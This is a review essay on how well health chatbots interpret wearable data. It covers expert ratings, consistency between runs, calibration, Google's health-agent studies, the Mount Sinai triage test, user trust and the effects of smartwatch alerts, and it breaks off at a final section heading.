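Advice can also get high ratings while misstating the data. In *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026), two physicians and three medical students compared sleep advice with the wearable records behind it in 30 cases, with two raters for each piece of advice. The physicians gave GPT Health an average of 4.41 out of 5 on 16 general items, including readability, but 3.80 for accuracy, meaning whether its statements matched the record. The researchers were comparing it with their own model,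 which scored 4.80 for accuracy. Training a model only on general ratings would do little to correct errors about the data.

Many benchmarks also reward a model for always answering. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,084 ten-option questions about the records of 200 real people. It excludes cases in which the data left the answer ambiguous, which makes the grading more reliable but also removes the cases in which a careful model should decline. A random guess has a 10% chance of scoring, while a refusal presumably has none. The 14 models tested got between 19.6% and 72.9% right, so even the best answered more than a quarter of these unambiguous questions wrongly.

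### Run-to-run variation

A language model writes one token at a time, usually picking each at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. An early choice can affect all the text that follows. Once a model has written the grade "F", the most natural continuation is a list of reasons for an F, even though the same data could have supplied reasons for a C.

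A health chatbot can also use different data each time. In Fowler's test, ChatGPT sometimes failed to use his age and gender or recent blood tests that it could access. Lowering the temperature would reduce the variation from word choice but would not ensure that the model retrieved the blood tests.

The best measurement of this variation between repeated runs comes from medication reviews, not wearables. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a system ten times on each patient's unchanged record from Britain's National Health Service. The results were highly consistent for only 27 of 190 patients. A second language model scored the reviews, but its scoring varied about five times less than the results did, so the scoring can't explain most of the inconsistency.

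Physicians' advice varies too. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* found in 2026 that physicians' ratings of preventive measures were more spread out than models' in all four scenarios it tested, with a typical spread of 0.77 to 1.39 points for physicians and 0.40 to 0.55 for models. Physicians presumably disagree partly because they have different experience and priorities, and a patient can ask them about those differences. Someone who gets an F from a chatbot has no reason to suspect that asking again would produce a B.

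A model can give consistent answers that are wrong, because it can repeat the same mistake. Claude's grades for Fowler varied much less than ChatGPT's, but Claude still relied too heavily on the VO2 max estimate.

### Poor calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident a model sounds, or says it is, and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are correct. A common way to measure the mismatch is to sort answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps:

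calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

A chatbot that was 90% confident in every explanation of a bad night but correct on only half of them would have a calibration error of 0.4. Calculating this error requires knowing which explanations were right. In the audit, nobody knew why the students had bad days, and in the summary study, there was no later outcome to check the summaries against. Both studies provide evidence about confident wording, which is related to calibration but distinct from it.

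Ayadi and colleagues looked at records with missing entries or low certainty. Without special instructions, the models stated about 30% of the sensitive claims from these records as definite, for example by saying that a cycle "is irregular" when the data only suggested that it might be. With instructions and definitions, the share fell to about 25%. These claims came from a minority of the summaries. The software identified caution by searching for words such as "may" and "likely", so it would count "you may have an infection" as suitably cautious, even though the audit could still count that sentence as overreach.

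In the audit, the stricter instructions reduced unsupported causes and diagnoses more consistently than they reduced overconfidence. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such instructions are better at stopping a model from adding claims than at making the remaining claims less confident.

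## How health assistants perform when clinicians grade their advice

Several teams have asked physicians and health coaches whether a chatbot's answers would be useful or dangerous to the person who asked. An audit that counts unsupported claims doesn't show this. Google ran most of these studies on its own systems, and the experts in those studies usually preferred the assistant with more tools or more information. An independent test of ChatGPT Health found that it often underestimated less obvious emergencies.

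### How Google's personal health agent divides the work

In October 2026, the trade publication Becker's reported on a Nature study of a Google health agent (Diaz, 2026, *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*). According to the article, the agent did better than Google's general model Gemini on personal health tasks but had safety gaps in 17% of its summaries. It appears to be the system described in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* by Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google, who say it is a research prototype not tied to any product.

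The prototype has three sub-agents, each a language model with its own instructions and tools:

- The data science agent plans a calculation on the person's wearable data, then writes and runs the code.
- The domain expert agent looks up medical literature and population statistics, and interprets the numbers alongside blood tests and medical history.
- The health coach agent asks about goals and obstacles before it suggests any changes.

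A fourth component, the orchestrator, assigns the work. If someone asks how to improve their sleep based on last week's data, the orchestrator puts the coach in charge and has the data science agent analyse the sleep records first. The coach then checks the draft answer for gaps and errors, and removes any question that the data could already answer, such as how long the person slept. Finally, the orchestrator saves the person's goals, preferences and results for later conversations. A saved mistake could resurface for weeks, like the imaginary supplement routine that Google's commercial coach kept asking about.

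The full system made an average of 6.5 language-model calls per reply and took 205 seconds, compared with three calls and 36 seconds for a single agent with similar abilities.

Heydari and colleagues tested the system on data from a study of 1,165 Fitbit users, who had completed questionnaires and given blood samples. They first checked the data science agent's plans for answering open questions such as "Am I getting more fit recently?" They used a language model to grade the plans, after comparing its scores with those given by human data scientists. The agent averaged 75.6%, compared with 53.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model it was built on.

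The largest difference was in checking whether there were enough data to answer the question. Gemini alone scored 5.3% on this item, and the agent scored 66.5%. In the earlier example of a week with two missing days, an ordinary model would probably have calculated a trend without considering the missing days. The agent would have been much more likely to check, though it still lost a third of the marks on this item.

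The agent also made errors when it turned a good plan into code. It passed 75.5% of 173 tests on its first attempt and 79.0% after up to five attempts, while Gemini passed 58.4% on its first attempt. The tests deliberately included difficult cases, such as those with very little data, so the agent may fail less often on everyday questions.

### What five physicians thought of the summaries

In the part of the study closest to a medical review, the domain expert agent, working alone, and Gemini 2.0 Pro each wrote health summaries for 30 of the participants from their wearable data, blood tests and questionnaires. Five physicians compared the summaries without knowing which system had written each one.

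| Physicians' judgement | Domain expert agent | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Covers what is clinically significant | 96.4% | 73.8% |
| Comprehensive | 96.4% | 64.2% |
| Connects different kinds of data | 79.4% | 50.0% |
| Cites credible sources | 77.6% | 42.7% |
| Useful or very useful before a doctor's visit | 65% | 30% |
| Not useful | 20% | 30% |

The physicians clearly preferred the agent's summaries and found them more trustworthy in 82.4% of direct comparisons. Some of this advantage was predictable because the agent, unlike the plain model, could search the web and a medical database for sources. The figures for connecting data and citing sources have standard errors of 14 to 18 percentage points, so the size of those two gaps is very uncertain. The physicians still rated a fifth of the agent's summaries as not useful.

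Sources may also raise trust more than they improve the answer. In another part of the study, 17 ordinary users rated replies to 50 health questions. They gave the agent 96.9% for trustworthiness and Gemini 38.7%, but rated Gemini slightly higher for basing its answers on the person's data (98.6% against 95.6%).

Heydari and colleagues describe the physicians' view of the agent's safety as "highly favorable", which is hard to reconcile with safety gaps in 17% of summaries unless most of the gaps were minor. A gap could be a missing reminder to see a doctor or, far more dangerously, a recommendation of hard exercise to someone with a serious heart condition.

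The 17% is also hard to interpret without the rate for Gemini's summaries. The agent would be a clear improvement if 30% of Gemini's summaries had gaps, but if only 5% did, the agent's longer, more complete summaries would have introduced new risks. If the Nature study used only 30 people, as the 2025 paper did, 17% would be five summaries, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 34%. The figure is still a useful warning that experts can prefer a system whose summaries often have safety problems.

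### Exam scores and coaching advice

In a 2025 Nature Medicine study, Khasentino and colleagues tested an earlier Google system, the Personal Health Large Language Model. They used two kinds of test: multiple-choice questions like those in professional exams on sleep medicine and fitness, and case studies that included wearable data. According to Heydari and colleagues, the case studies covered a narrow range of sleep and fitness insights, and Khasentino's team did not look deeply at how well the model reasoned about numbers.

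A high exam score is weak evidence of good advice. An exam question states the relevant facts and lists the correct answer among the options, whereas someone with a watch supplies months of readings and may not know what to ask. Heydari and colleagues reused the sleep and fitness questions and added others on hormones and the heart, for a total of 2,145. The domain expert agent got 83.6% right and Gemini 2.0 Pro 81.8%, a difference of about 39 questions, yet physicians rated the agent's summaries as useful more than twice as often as Gemini's.

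Diagnosis from people's own descriptions was much harder than the exam. Heydari and colleagues gave the agent 1,511 accounts of symptoms, without wearable data, from people who later reported their diagnosis. The agent's first suggestion was correct in 46.1% of cases, and its top ten included the correct diagnosis in 84.5%. A comparison system built for diagnosis was correct on its first suggestion in 41.4% of cases. These figures depend on people reporting their diagnosis correctly and on a language model correctly matching the suggestions to the reported diagnoses.

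In a separate test of coaching, 31 volunteers talked to both the health coach agent and a Gemini model given a simple instruction to act as a coach. Three professional coaches compared the transcripts without knowing which system produced which. They preferred the agent for credibility in 66.7% of the comparisons but for the quality of its recommendations in only 53.8%. The second figure is 50 of 93 comparisons, which could easily be chance, so there is little evidence that the agent's recommendations were better.

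The coaches also gave the simple version slightly higher marks for measuring progress. Any bias probably favoured the agent, because all three coaches were among those whose interviews had shaped its design. They may have recognised the style of coaching they had recommended and marked it higher.

To test the complete system, the researchers chose 50 participants from the Fitbit study and wrote a background story for each. Gemini 2.0 Flash then played each participant in conversations with three systems. Five experts in fitness, nutrition and sport rated overall quality at 84.8% for the full agent, 70.8% for a version whose sub-agents answered in parallel, and 65.2% for a single agent. These experts were qualified to judge coaching, but a physician might have noticed medical errors they missed. A simulated user may also be more cooperative than a real person, who can forget to mention a medication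 or leave out an embarrassing symptom.

### SensorFM and the value of a prediction

Language models handle raw sensor data poorly, so another Google team trained a separate model to interpret the data first. Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe this model, SensorFM, in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*. SensorFM was trained on more than a trillion minutes of readings from five million people. It learned by filling in hidden parts of the recordings, so nobody had to label the recordings with diagnoses.

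The researchers then trained small add-on programs to predict 35 outcomes from SensorFM's output, including cardiovascular conditions, sleep problems and depression. They tested these programs on data from 13,985 people. The predictions beat those based on conventional features of the sensor data on 34 of the 35 tasks, and beat those based only on demographic details, such as age, on 24 of 30.

To find out whether the predictions improved health advice, Narayanswamy and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write three summaries for each of 31 real people. All three used the person's demographic details and daily wearable figures:

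- The first also used SensorFM's predictions, such as whether the person had high blood pressure.
- The second used the person's recorded health status instead of the predictions.
- The third used nothing else, which makes it the closest to what a chatbot connected only to a watch would write.

Four clinicians rated the summaries on relevance, personalisation, use of context, justification of statements, and potential harm. They did not know which information Gemini had received. Each clinician rated three summaries for each of 31 people on all five items, giving 1,860 ratings in total.

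The summaries with SensorFM's predictions and those with the recorded health status both scored significantly better than the third kind on all five items, including harm. The SensorFM result is some of the most direct evidence that a specialised model can make wearable-based advice safer. But the significance tests show only that the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, not how large the improvement was or how many summaries could have hurt someone.

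Narayanswamy and colleagues found no significant difference between summaries based on predictions and those based on recorded health status, and conclude that the two give the agent comparable information. That conclusion is too strong for a study of 31 people. A study that small can easily miss a real difference, and showing equivalence requires deciding in advance how large a difference would matter and then ruling out a difference that large. The recorded status was also imperfect, because many outcomes were self-reported or came from questionnaires.

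A more basic problem is that an average rating can't show what happened when SensorFM was wrong. Suppose it predicts high blood pressure in someone whose blood pressure is normal. Gemini could write a relevant, personal and well-argued summary about lowering it, and a clinician without a cuff reading would have little reason to object. A better test would include a fourth kind of summary, based on deliberately false predictions. If clinicians rated those almost as highly as the summaries based on SensorFM's actual predictions, the improvement would come from giving Gemini specific predictions, whether or not they were true.

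The researchers acknowledge other limits of the study. The clinicians read a single summary and could not ask follow-up questions. All the data came from Fitbit and Pixel devices, and SensorFM may not work as well with other brands. SensorFM also receives only one value per minute for each measure, which omits the timing of individual heartbeats, so the study provides little evidence about heart rhythm. Narayanswamy and colleagues intend the predictions for screening and tracking, not diagnosis.

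### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

The Google studies mostly compared one system with another. A system can be rated better in most of those comparisons and still give dangerous advice, if the alternative is worse. Tests of triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care, use a fixed standard instead, since physicians can agree on the right answer before a chatbot is given the case.

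Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues, listed in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, tested ChatGPT Health this way and published the results in Nature Medicine in early 2026. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that clinicians wrote 60 cases in 21 areas of medicine, and three physicians independently rated each as non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or an emergency. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions with different background details, producing 960 responses.

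ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the physicians had in 52% of the cases they agreed were emergencies. Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reports that it recommended delayed outpatient care in these cases. The errors were concentrated in less obvious emergencies. In some of them, the explanation mentioned the warning signs but the recommendation did not reflect them. A reader who checked only that the explanation covered the right symptoms could have concluded that the advice was sound.

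This is strong evidence that ChatGPT Health could seriously underestimate an emergency, but weaker evidence of how often it would do so in practice. The errors clustered in the less obvious emergencies, so the 52% shouldn't be applied to emergencies in general. The 16 versions of a case are also not independent tests, because one misunderstanding can produce 16 errors. The test took place within two months of the product's launch, and OpenAI may have changed the model since.

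Over-triage matters as well as under-triage. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never under-triage anyone, but it would over-triage nearly all of them, causing unnecessary fear, cost and crowding. Over-triage could be the more common error for people who ask about a wearable alert, since most alerts for a rare condition are false.

The test can't settle that question because it used cases written by clinicians, not readings from a watch or ring, so its relevance to wearables is indirect. If a model can underestimate an emergency when a clinician has selected and described the important facts, there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better when those facts are scattered through months of heart rate and sleep data. But a watch could supply a useful fact that the person wouldn't have mentioned, such as a resting heart rate that has been high for days.

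The Google and Mount Sinai studies measured different things, so the contrast between their results doesn't show that Google's ratings were biased. A physician could find a summary useful before an appointment and still not want the same system to decide whether the patient should go to hospital that night. There is still good reason to want independent replication of the Google studies, because Google's researchers designed the systems, chose the comparisons and wrote the rating questions, whereas the Mount Sinai team had no product to defend.

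### Rare errors, outcomes and real users

Studies of about 30 people are too small to detect rare errors. If physicians read summaries for 30 people and found no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous summaries could still be almost 10%. Adding physicians makes each judgement more reliable but doesn't change this limit, because they all read summaries for the same 30 people.

Even rare errors matter when a chatbot is widely used. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. If one in 10,000 of them got a dangerous answer, that would be more than 30,000 people a week. At that rate, researchers would have to review about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding one dangerous answer. Physicians can't realistically review that many by hand, so researchers have to look for severe errors by writing difficult cases, as the Mount Sinai team did.

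Averages make severe errors harder to notice. If clinicians give 99 summaries a safety score of 5 out of 5 and one summary the lowest score, 1, the average is 4.96. A study that reports only the average would make this system look almost perfect, even if the one bad summary told someone to ignore a heart attack.

Experts can also overlook errors that they can't easily check. Checking every claim against the data is slow. In the overreach audit, a language model did this checking, whereas physicians in the rating studies made broader judgements about a whole summary.

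None of the ratings measured health outcomes. A physician who calls a summary useful is predicting that it will help, but it may not if the person misunderstands it, ignores it or worries about it. Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the decisive test for such tools is how they perform in real triage, where he thinks human clinicians still do better. Studies of lay users partly address this problem by testing what people do with the advice.

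Information about harm after release is also scarce. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when a chatbot's health advice hurts someone, no record exists outside the company, the user has no channel to report it, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. If that is right, a low count of documented injuries is weak evidence of safety.

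Google has started to study real patients with a different medical chatbot, AMIE. Schaekermann (2026) describes a supervised clinic study of AMIE in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Google Research has also announced a larger trial in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. Random assignment would let researchers compare what happens to patients with and without the AI, including harms that a physician reading a summary could not have predicted.

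## How people trust and act on the advice

A wrong answer about a wearable reading causes harm mostly through what the person does next. A false alarm can lead to unnecessary worry, appointments and tests, while false reassurance can lead someone to put off care they need. Most of the evidence on false alarms comes from people who had a watch but no chatbot, and most of the evidence on trust comes from chatbot answers unrelated to wearables.

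### Use and attitudes in 2026

About a third of US adults ask chatbots about their health. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had done so in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a share of 34% from a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June. A quarter of all adults in the Pew survey said they used chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

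In the Pew survey, 47% of people who used chatbots for health information called it extremely or very helpful, and another 48% called it somewhat helpful. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. A single poll can't show whether using a chatbot builds trust or whether people who already trust chatbots are more likely to use them. High helpfulness ratings are also weak evidence of accuracy, because users who never learn that an answer was wrong have no reason to rate it lower.

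People are warier of AI in their own medical care. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that in the same June survey, 60% said they were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to make patients' health worse rose from 29% in 2022 to 45%. Among adults who are more concerned than excited about AI, 21% still use chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who are more excited.

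### Whether readers can recognise a weak answer

Overtrust means relying on advice more than its accuracy warrants, so detecting it requires measuring both trust and accuracy. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 2024; published in NEJM AI in 2025). Four physicians judged 56% of the AI answers accurate. The researchers then selected 30 accurate AI answers, 30 less accurate ones and 30 answers from doctors.

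In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten randomly chosen answers without knowing who wrote them. They imagined having asked each question themselves.

| Reader's rating | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfying (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
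| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

The less accurate AI answers did about as well as the doctors' answers on every measure, and readers rated them only slightly lower for trust than the accurate AI answers. The last two rows, which come closest to measuring behaviour, show no significant differences among the three groups. The experiment therefore offers no good evidence that people would follow AI advice more readily than a doctor's, but it suggests that poor accuracy would do little to deter them from following it.

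One question was whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". A reader who doesn't know the condition could easily mistake that for sensible caution.

The experiment may overstate the problem. The physicians who sorted the AI answers evidently knew that AI had written them. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy, so some answers in the "less accurate" group may have been reasonable. That group also included answers that most of the physicians had marked only "maybe". The doctors' answers were also a weak standard, because they were short forum posts, some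 with typos, and readers found them harder to understand than either kind of AI answer.

Shekar and colleagues also asked 98 people to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. The participants were right 50% to 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and rated their confidence at roughly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. People seem similarly sure that they can judge content. In a later KFF poll, most people who used social media or AI for health information were confident that they could tell true from false, and few took steps to check.

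In a third experiment, the researchers randomly told readers that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label raised trust in the accurate AI answers but made no significant difference to trust in the less accurate ones, so people told that an AI had written a weak answer were not noticeably more suspicious of it.

### What can go wrong between person and model

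A model that answers accurately in a test may still fail to help the people who use it. In a 2026 Nature Medicine study by Bean and colleagues, language models alone did far better than the people who consulted them. Shekar's experiments could not have detected such a gap, because each participant read one finished answer to somebody else's question and could not reply.

People may leave out relevant information when they ask a model for advice. Someone with a racing pulse may not mention the decongestant they took at lunch because they don't know it matters. A doctor would probably ask about medication, but a chatbot that answers immediately has to work with what the person typed.

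People may also go wrong after they get the advice, when they have to choose among several suggestions. In Google's test on people's own accounts of their symptoms, the agent was much more likely to include the correct diagnosis in its top ten than to put it first. A researcher could count either result as a success, but someone who needs such a list probably can't reliably pick the right diagnosis from it. Even someone who does may misjudge how soon to act on it.

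A connected watch would supply some of the missing facts, but the user would still have to mention the chest pain or the decongestant. People may also volunteer less if they think a model with thousands of readings needs no more information. They can trust the advice too much or too little, and more scepticism would not help someone who dismisses a correct warning.

### Anxiety and health care after watch alerts

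The best-known evidence on false alarms concerns people who already have atrial fibrillation. In *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (2024), Lindsey Rosman's team at the University of North Carolina compared 83 patients who used a wearable with 89 who didn't, matched on recorded characteristics. Their average age was about 73. Over nine months, the wearable users were more preoccupied with their symptoms and more concerned about their treatment. They also had more ECGs, heart ultrasounds and ablations (procedures that scar small areas of heart tissue to stop the irregular rhythm). One in five wearable users felt intense fear and anxiety when notified of an irregular rhythm, according to UNC School of Medicine's *Wearable devices can increase health anxiety*.

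*Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use* (2021), an earlier and much larger study, supports the same conclusion. It followed 16,320 patients with atrial fibrillation for 90 days. Patients who used wearables received more health care, especially ablations, but their pulse rates were similar to those of the other patients. Lower pulse rates would have been one likely sign that the extra care controlled the condition better, though 90 days is a short time and ablation targets rhythm more than rate.

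The 2024 study did not assign watches at random, so its result does not establish that wearables can amplify anxiety, although UNC School of Medicine presents it that way. People who already worry about their heart, or who have more troublesome episodes, have more reason to buy a watch, and matching on medical records can't fully correct for that. Worry is itself associated with heavier use of care. *Symptom Preoccupation in Atrial Fibrillation and its Association With Quality of Life*, a survey of 409 Swedish patients that was not about wearables, found fear of symptoms and avoidance in 37% and linked this to a rate of health-care use 1.67 times as high.

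In the Pulsewatch trial, 85 stroke survivors used an experimental smartwatch app and wore an ECG patch at the same time for 14 days, so researchers could tell which of the app's alerts were false. *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches* (Tran, Filippaios et al., 2023) reports that 15 people received alerts and that the patch showed no atrial fibrillation in 10 of them. Those 10 did not become significantly more anxious than people who received no alerts. But their ratings of their own physical health fell by about 7.5 points relative to that group, on a scale where the population average is normally set to 50, and they became less confident about managing their symptoms.

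The fall came almost entirely from the five people who had more than two false alerts. Their ratings dropped by 14 points, compared with 1 point for the five who had one or two. More false alerts may have caused a larger drop, but with five people in each group, a bad fortnight for a couple of them could also explain the difference. The alerts may not have been the cause at all, because Tran and colleagues traced 11 of the 35 false alerts to other irregularities, such as extra beats, which can make a person feel unwell whether or not a watch reports them.

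In a Michigan study, researchers assessed 76 people after an irregular heartbeat notification. Of these, 34% reported mild anxiety about the notification and 8% reported moderate anxiety, according to *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals*. Most of the notifications came from a blood pressure cuff, not a watch. Participants could also call the study team for advice, which ordinary watch owners can't do.

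Patients' actions at home are harder to count than clinic visits. In *Experiences of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Using Technology to Personalize Self-Care Decision-Making*, an interview study, patients described using watch readings to diagnose their own episodes and then changing how much alcohol or caffeine they drank, or how many social commitments they took on. Cutting down on alcohol is harmless even if the reading was wrong, but a patient who gives up volunteering because of false alerts suffers a real loss that no medical record would show.

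### What clinics found

To study the effects of the first Apple Watch pulse alerts, Mayo Clinic doctors searched clinical notes from December 2018 to April 2019 and found 264 patients whose records mentioned an abnormal pulse detected with the watch. Muoio reports in *Apple Watch's abnormal pulse feature driving many unnecessary healthcare visits* that 11.4% of these patients were newly diagnosed with a heart rhythm disorder that called for action. Of the patients without symptoms, 60.9% underwent diagnostic tests.

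Only about 41 of the 264 records mentioned an alert. The others may have involved people who checked their pulse on the watch and were concerned by the reading. Doctors made a diagnosis in 15% of the people with a recorded alert, and in one of the 15 people who had an alert but no symptoms.

The other visits may still have been useful, since many of these patients had symptoms and a normal result can be worth having. The yield was also low partly because some people used the feature outside its intended limits. Twenty-two per cent already had atrial fibrillation, so finding it would not have been a new diagnosis, and 8.7% were under 22, the feature's minimum age. The review is now dated and covers only the first months of one feature, but the misuse it describes remains relevant because a chatbot will comment on a reading from anyone who pastes it in.

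Newer trials show that wearables don't necessarily increase the use of emergency care. *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026) describes EQUAL, a randomised trial in the Netherlands of people aged 65 or older with a raised risk of stroke. According to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*, the 437 participants received either standard care or an Apple Watch, and a trained team reviewed the watch's ECGs within 24 hours. Over six months, the watch raised the share of people diagnosed with atrial fibrillation by 7.3 percentage points. More than half of the cases in the watch group caused no symptoms, so those patients would have had no reason to see a doctor.

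Emergency visits were slightly less common with the watch (5.9% versus 8.3%), but the trial was too small to establish a difference or to show whether the extra diagnoses prevented strokes. Earlier trials of screening for atrial fibrillation have had mixed results on stroke prevention, according to TCTMD.

Another randomised trial gave watches to patients who had just had an ablation. Those who monitored themselves found out sooner if their rhythm problem returned and had fewer unplanned hospital stays than patients under standard care, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow Up Post AFib Ablation* (2026). The observational studies found nearly the opposite. The most likely explanation is that random assignment removed the difference between people who choose to buy a watch and people who don't, and that patients in both trials had a defined plan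 for what to do with a reading, unlike a person who gets an alert at home and asks a chatbot about it.

### False reassurance and delayed care

False reassurance is much harder to study than false alarms. The Mayo doctors could count clinic visits caused by false alarms because those visits were recorded. No record is made when someone stays at home because a chatbot told them their palpitations were harmless, and if they fall ill later, the hospital may never learn about the conversation. There is therefore more evidence on false alarms, but this doesn't mean that they do more harm.

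Apple's hypertension alerts miss many cases, and ChatGPT Health underestimated many of the emergencies in the Mount Sinai test, so both can give users false reassurance. Evidence is missing on how often people then avoid seeing a doctor when they need one.

Surveys give only a rough idea of how people act on the advice. KFF found that 58% of people who had used AI for advice about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. The rest include people who asked about minor problems that got better by themselves, such as a sore knee, and perhaps people who should have gone to hospital. KFF did not ask what the chatbot had recommended or whether the person turned out to be ill. Among all adults aged 18 to 29, 21% had asked AI about their physical health and then not followed up, about twice the share in older groups. Young adults are also healthier on average, so fewer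 of them would have needed to follow up.

To measure delays in care, researchers would have to record what the chatbot recommended to each person and then find out what happened to them, including those who never sought care. They would also need a comparison group without a chatbot, because people put off seeing doctors for many other reasons.

When a chatbot interprets watch alerts, reducing one of the two kinds of harm can increase the other. A chatbot could spare people much worry by explaining that many alerts are false. In EQUAL, 37 people had at least one watch ECG initially labelled atrial fibrillation, and doctors confirmed the condition in 20 of them. Telling all 37 not to worry would have correctly reassured 17 people and falsely reassured 20, all of whom started taking blood thinners after their diagnosis. Sending all 37 to an emergency department would have been right for those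 20 and wrong for the other 17. A chatbot can do better than either policy only if it has information that distinguishes the two groups, which a calmer or more urgent tone doesn't provide.

### Whether personal data adds to trust

People probably trust an answer that mentions their heart rate last Tuesday more than a general one, even when its conclusion is wrong, because it seems to come from somebody who has examined their case. This is hard to test because connecting a wearable usually changes several other things at the same time.

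A small study from Lahore, Pakistan, is the nearest to a test. Ahsan, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs*, built Guardian Angel, a wristband without a screen whose parts cost $12.72, for use in low- and middle-income countries. A language model interprets its readings and sends explanations and advice through the messaging app WhatsApp, where the wearer can ask questions by text or voice. Twenty university students used it for 96 hours each and completed the same survey before and after:

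| Self-rating (1 to 5) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Access to health data | 2.15 | 4.00 |
| Awareness of own heart rate | 2.15 | 3.85 |
| Understanding of health data | 3.05 | 3.60 |
| Trust in AI | 3.25 | 3.80 |
| Being proactive about health | 2.90 | 3.00 |

The students' trust rose by 0.55 points, but the study had no control group. The rise could have come from seeing their own readings, from the reminders, charts and daily summaries that accompanied them, from four days of friendly messages, or from a wish to please the researchers who had built the system.

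The rise in trust looks less justified given how inaccurate the readings were. In a separate test on 1,003 recordings from a public collection, the language model's heart rate estimates were off by about 12 beats per minute on average. A conventional algorithm was off by 22 beats, and it gave no reading for about 30% of the recordings because the signal was too poor. The language model always gave a number. Ahsan and colleagues regard this as an advantage and argue that gaps in the data undermine users' trust. But giving no reading is sometimes correct, and users whose trust depends on always getting one probably trust the system too much.

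One student, shocked by high heart rate readings, concluded "My judgment is quite wrong." With errors of that size, the student's judgment may have been right and the wristband wrong. Another said that knowing their heart rate helped them link it with their blood glucose, which the wristband doesn't measure and nobody can infer from a pulse reading. The researchers present this comment as an example of users connecting their data with action. It is also a reason to be careful with self-rated understanding, because people can feel better informed after learning something false. A short quiz before and after on what the readings meant would have been more convincing evidence of understanding.

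In Google's study of its prototype health agent, lay users trusted the agent far more than plain Gemini, even though both almost always based their answers on the person's data. This suggests that other features may matter more for trust than personal data. But because both systems used the data, the comparison can't show what would have happened without it.

Neither Guardian Angel nor Shekar's experiments isolate the effect of personal data on trust. A proper test would give two groups the same advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and quote the person's own readings to only one group. Personal data would have increased overtrust if the group that saw its own readings followed the wrong advice more often, and would have helped if that group followed only the right advice more often. KFF found that 41% of people who use AI for health had uploaded personal medical information, but this doesn't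 show that personal data made them trust the advice more. They may simply have wanted a more useful answer, and 65% of those who had uploaded information were worried about its privacy.

### When the alternative is no advice

Comparing a chatbot with a doctor is unfair when no doctor is available. In the KFF poll, 19% of people who used AI for health said a major reason for doing so was being unable to afford a provider, and 18% cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Cost was a major reason for 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000. Among users under 30, 38% cited the lack of a provider or appointment.

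Others have a doctor but need an explanation sooner. For 28% of users, a major reason was that they received test results before they could discuss them with anyone. A chatbot can help them by explaining a term or listing questions to ask at the appointment, where the doctor has a good chance of catching any error. In the Pew survey, 18% of all adults said they used chatbots for health information that they were uncomfortable talking about. Some of them would not have asked anyone otherwise.

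Guardian Angel's aim is also reasonable. A wristband with $13 of parts and an app that people already have could reach many people who will never own an Apple Watch, and users could ask questions in their own language as well as English. The trial can't show that it would help these people, because its participants were digitally skilled students. The researchers plan a second phase with 60 people of different ages and levels of literacy.

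People without a doctor have the most to gain from good health advice, but they also have the least protection when it is wrong. After a false alarm, an insured patient may lose an afternoon and pay a small fee, while an uninsured patient may face a large bill or live with the fear of an untreated illness. If the chatbot wrongly reassures people without a doctor, they have no upcoming appointment where someone might catch the mistake. Telling them to see a doctor, the safest standard answer, helps little unless the chatbot also explains how urgent the problem is and where they could get affordable care.

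## Disclaimers, refusals and automated checks

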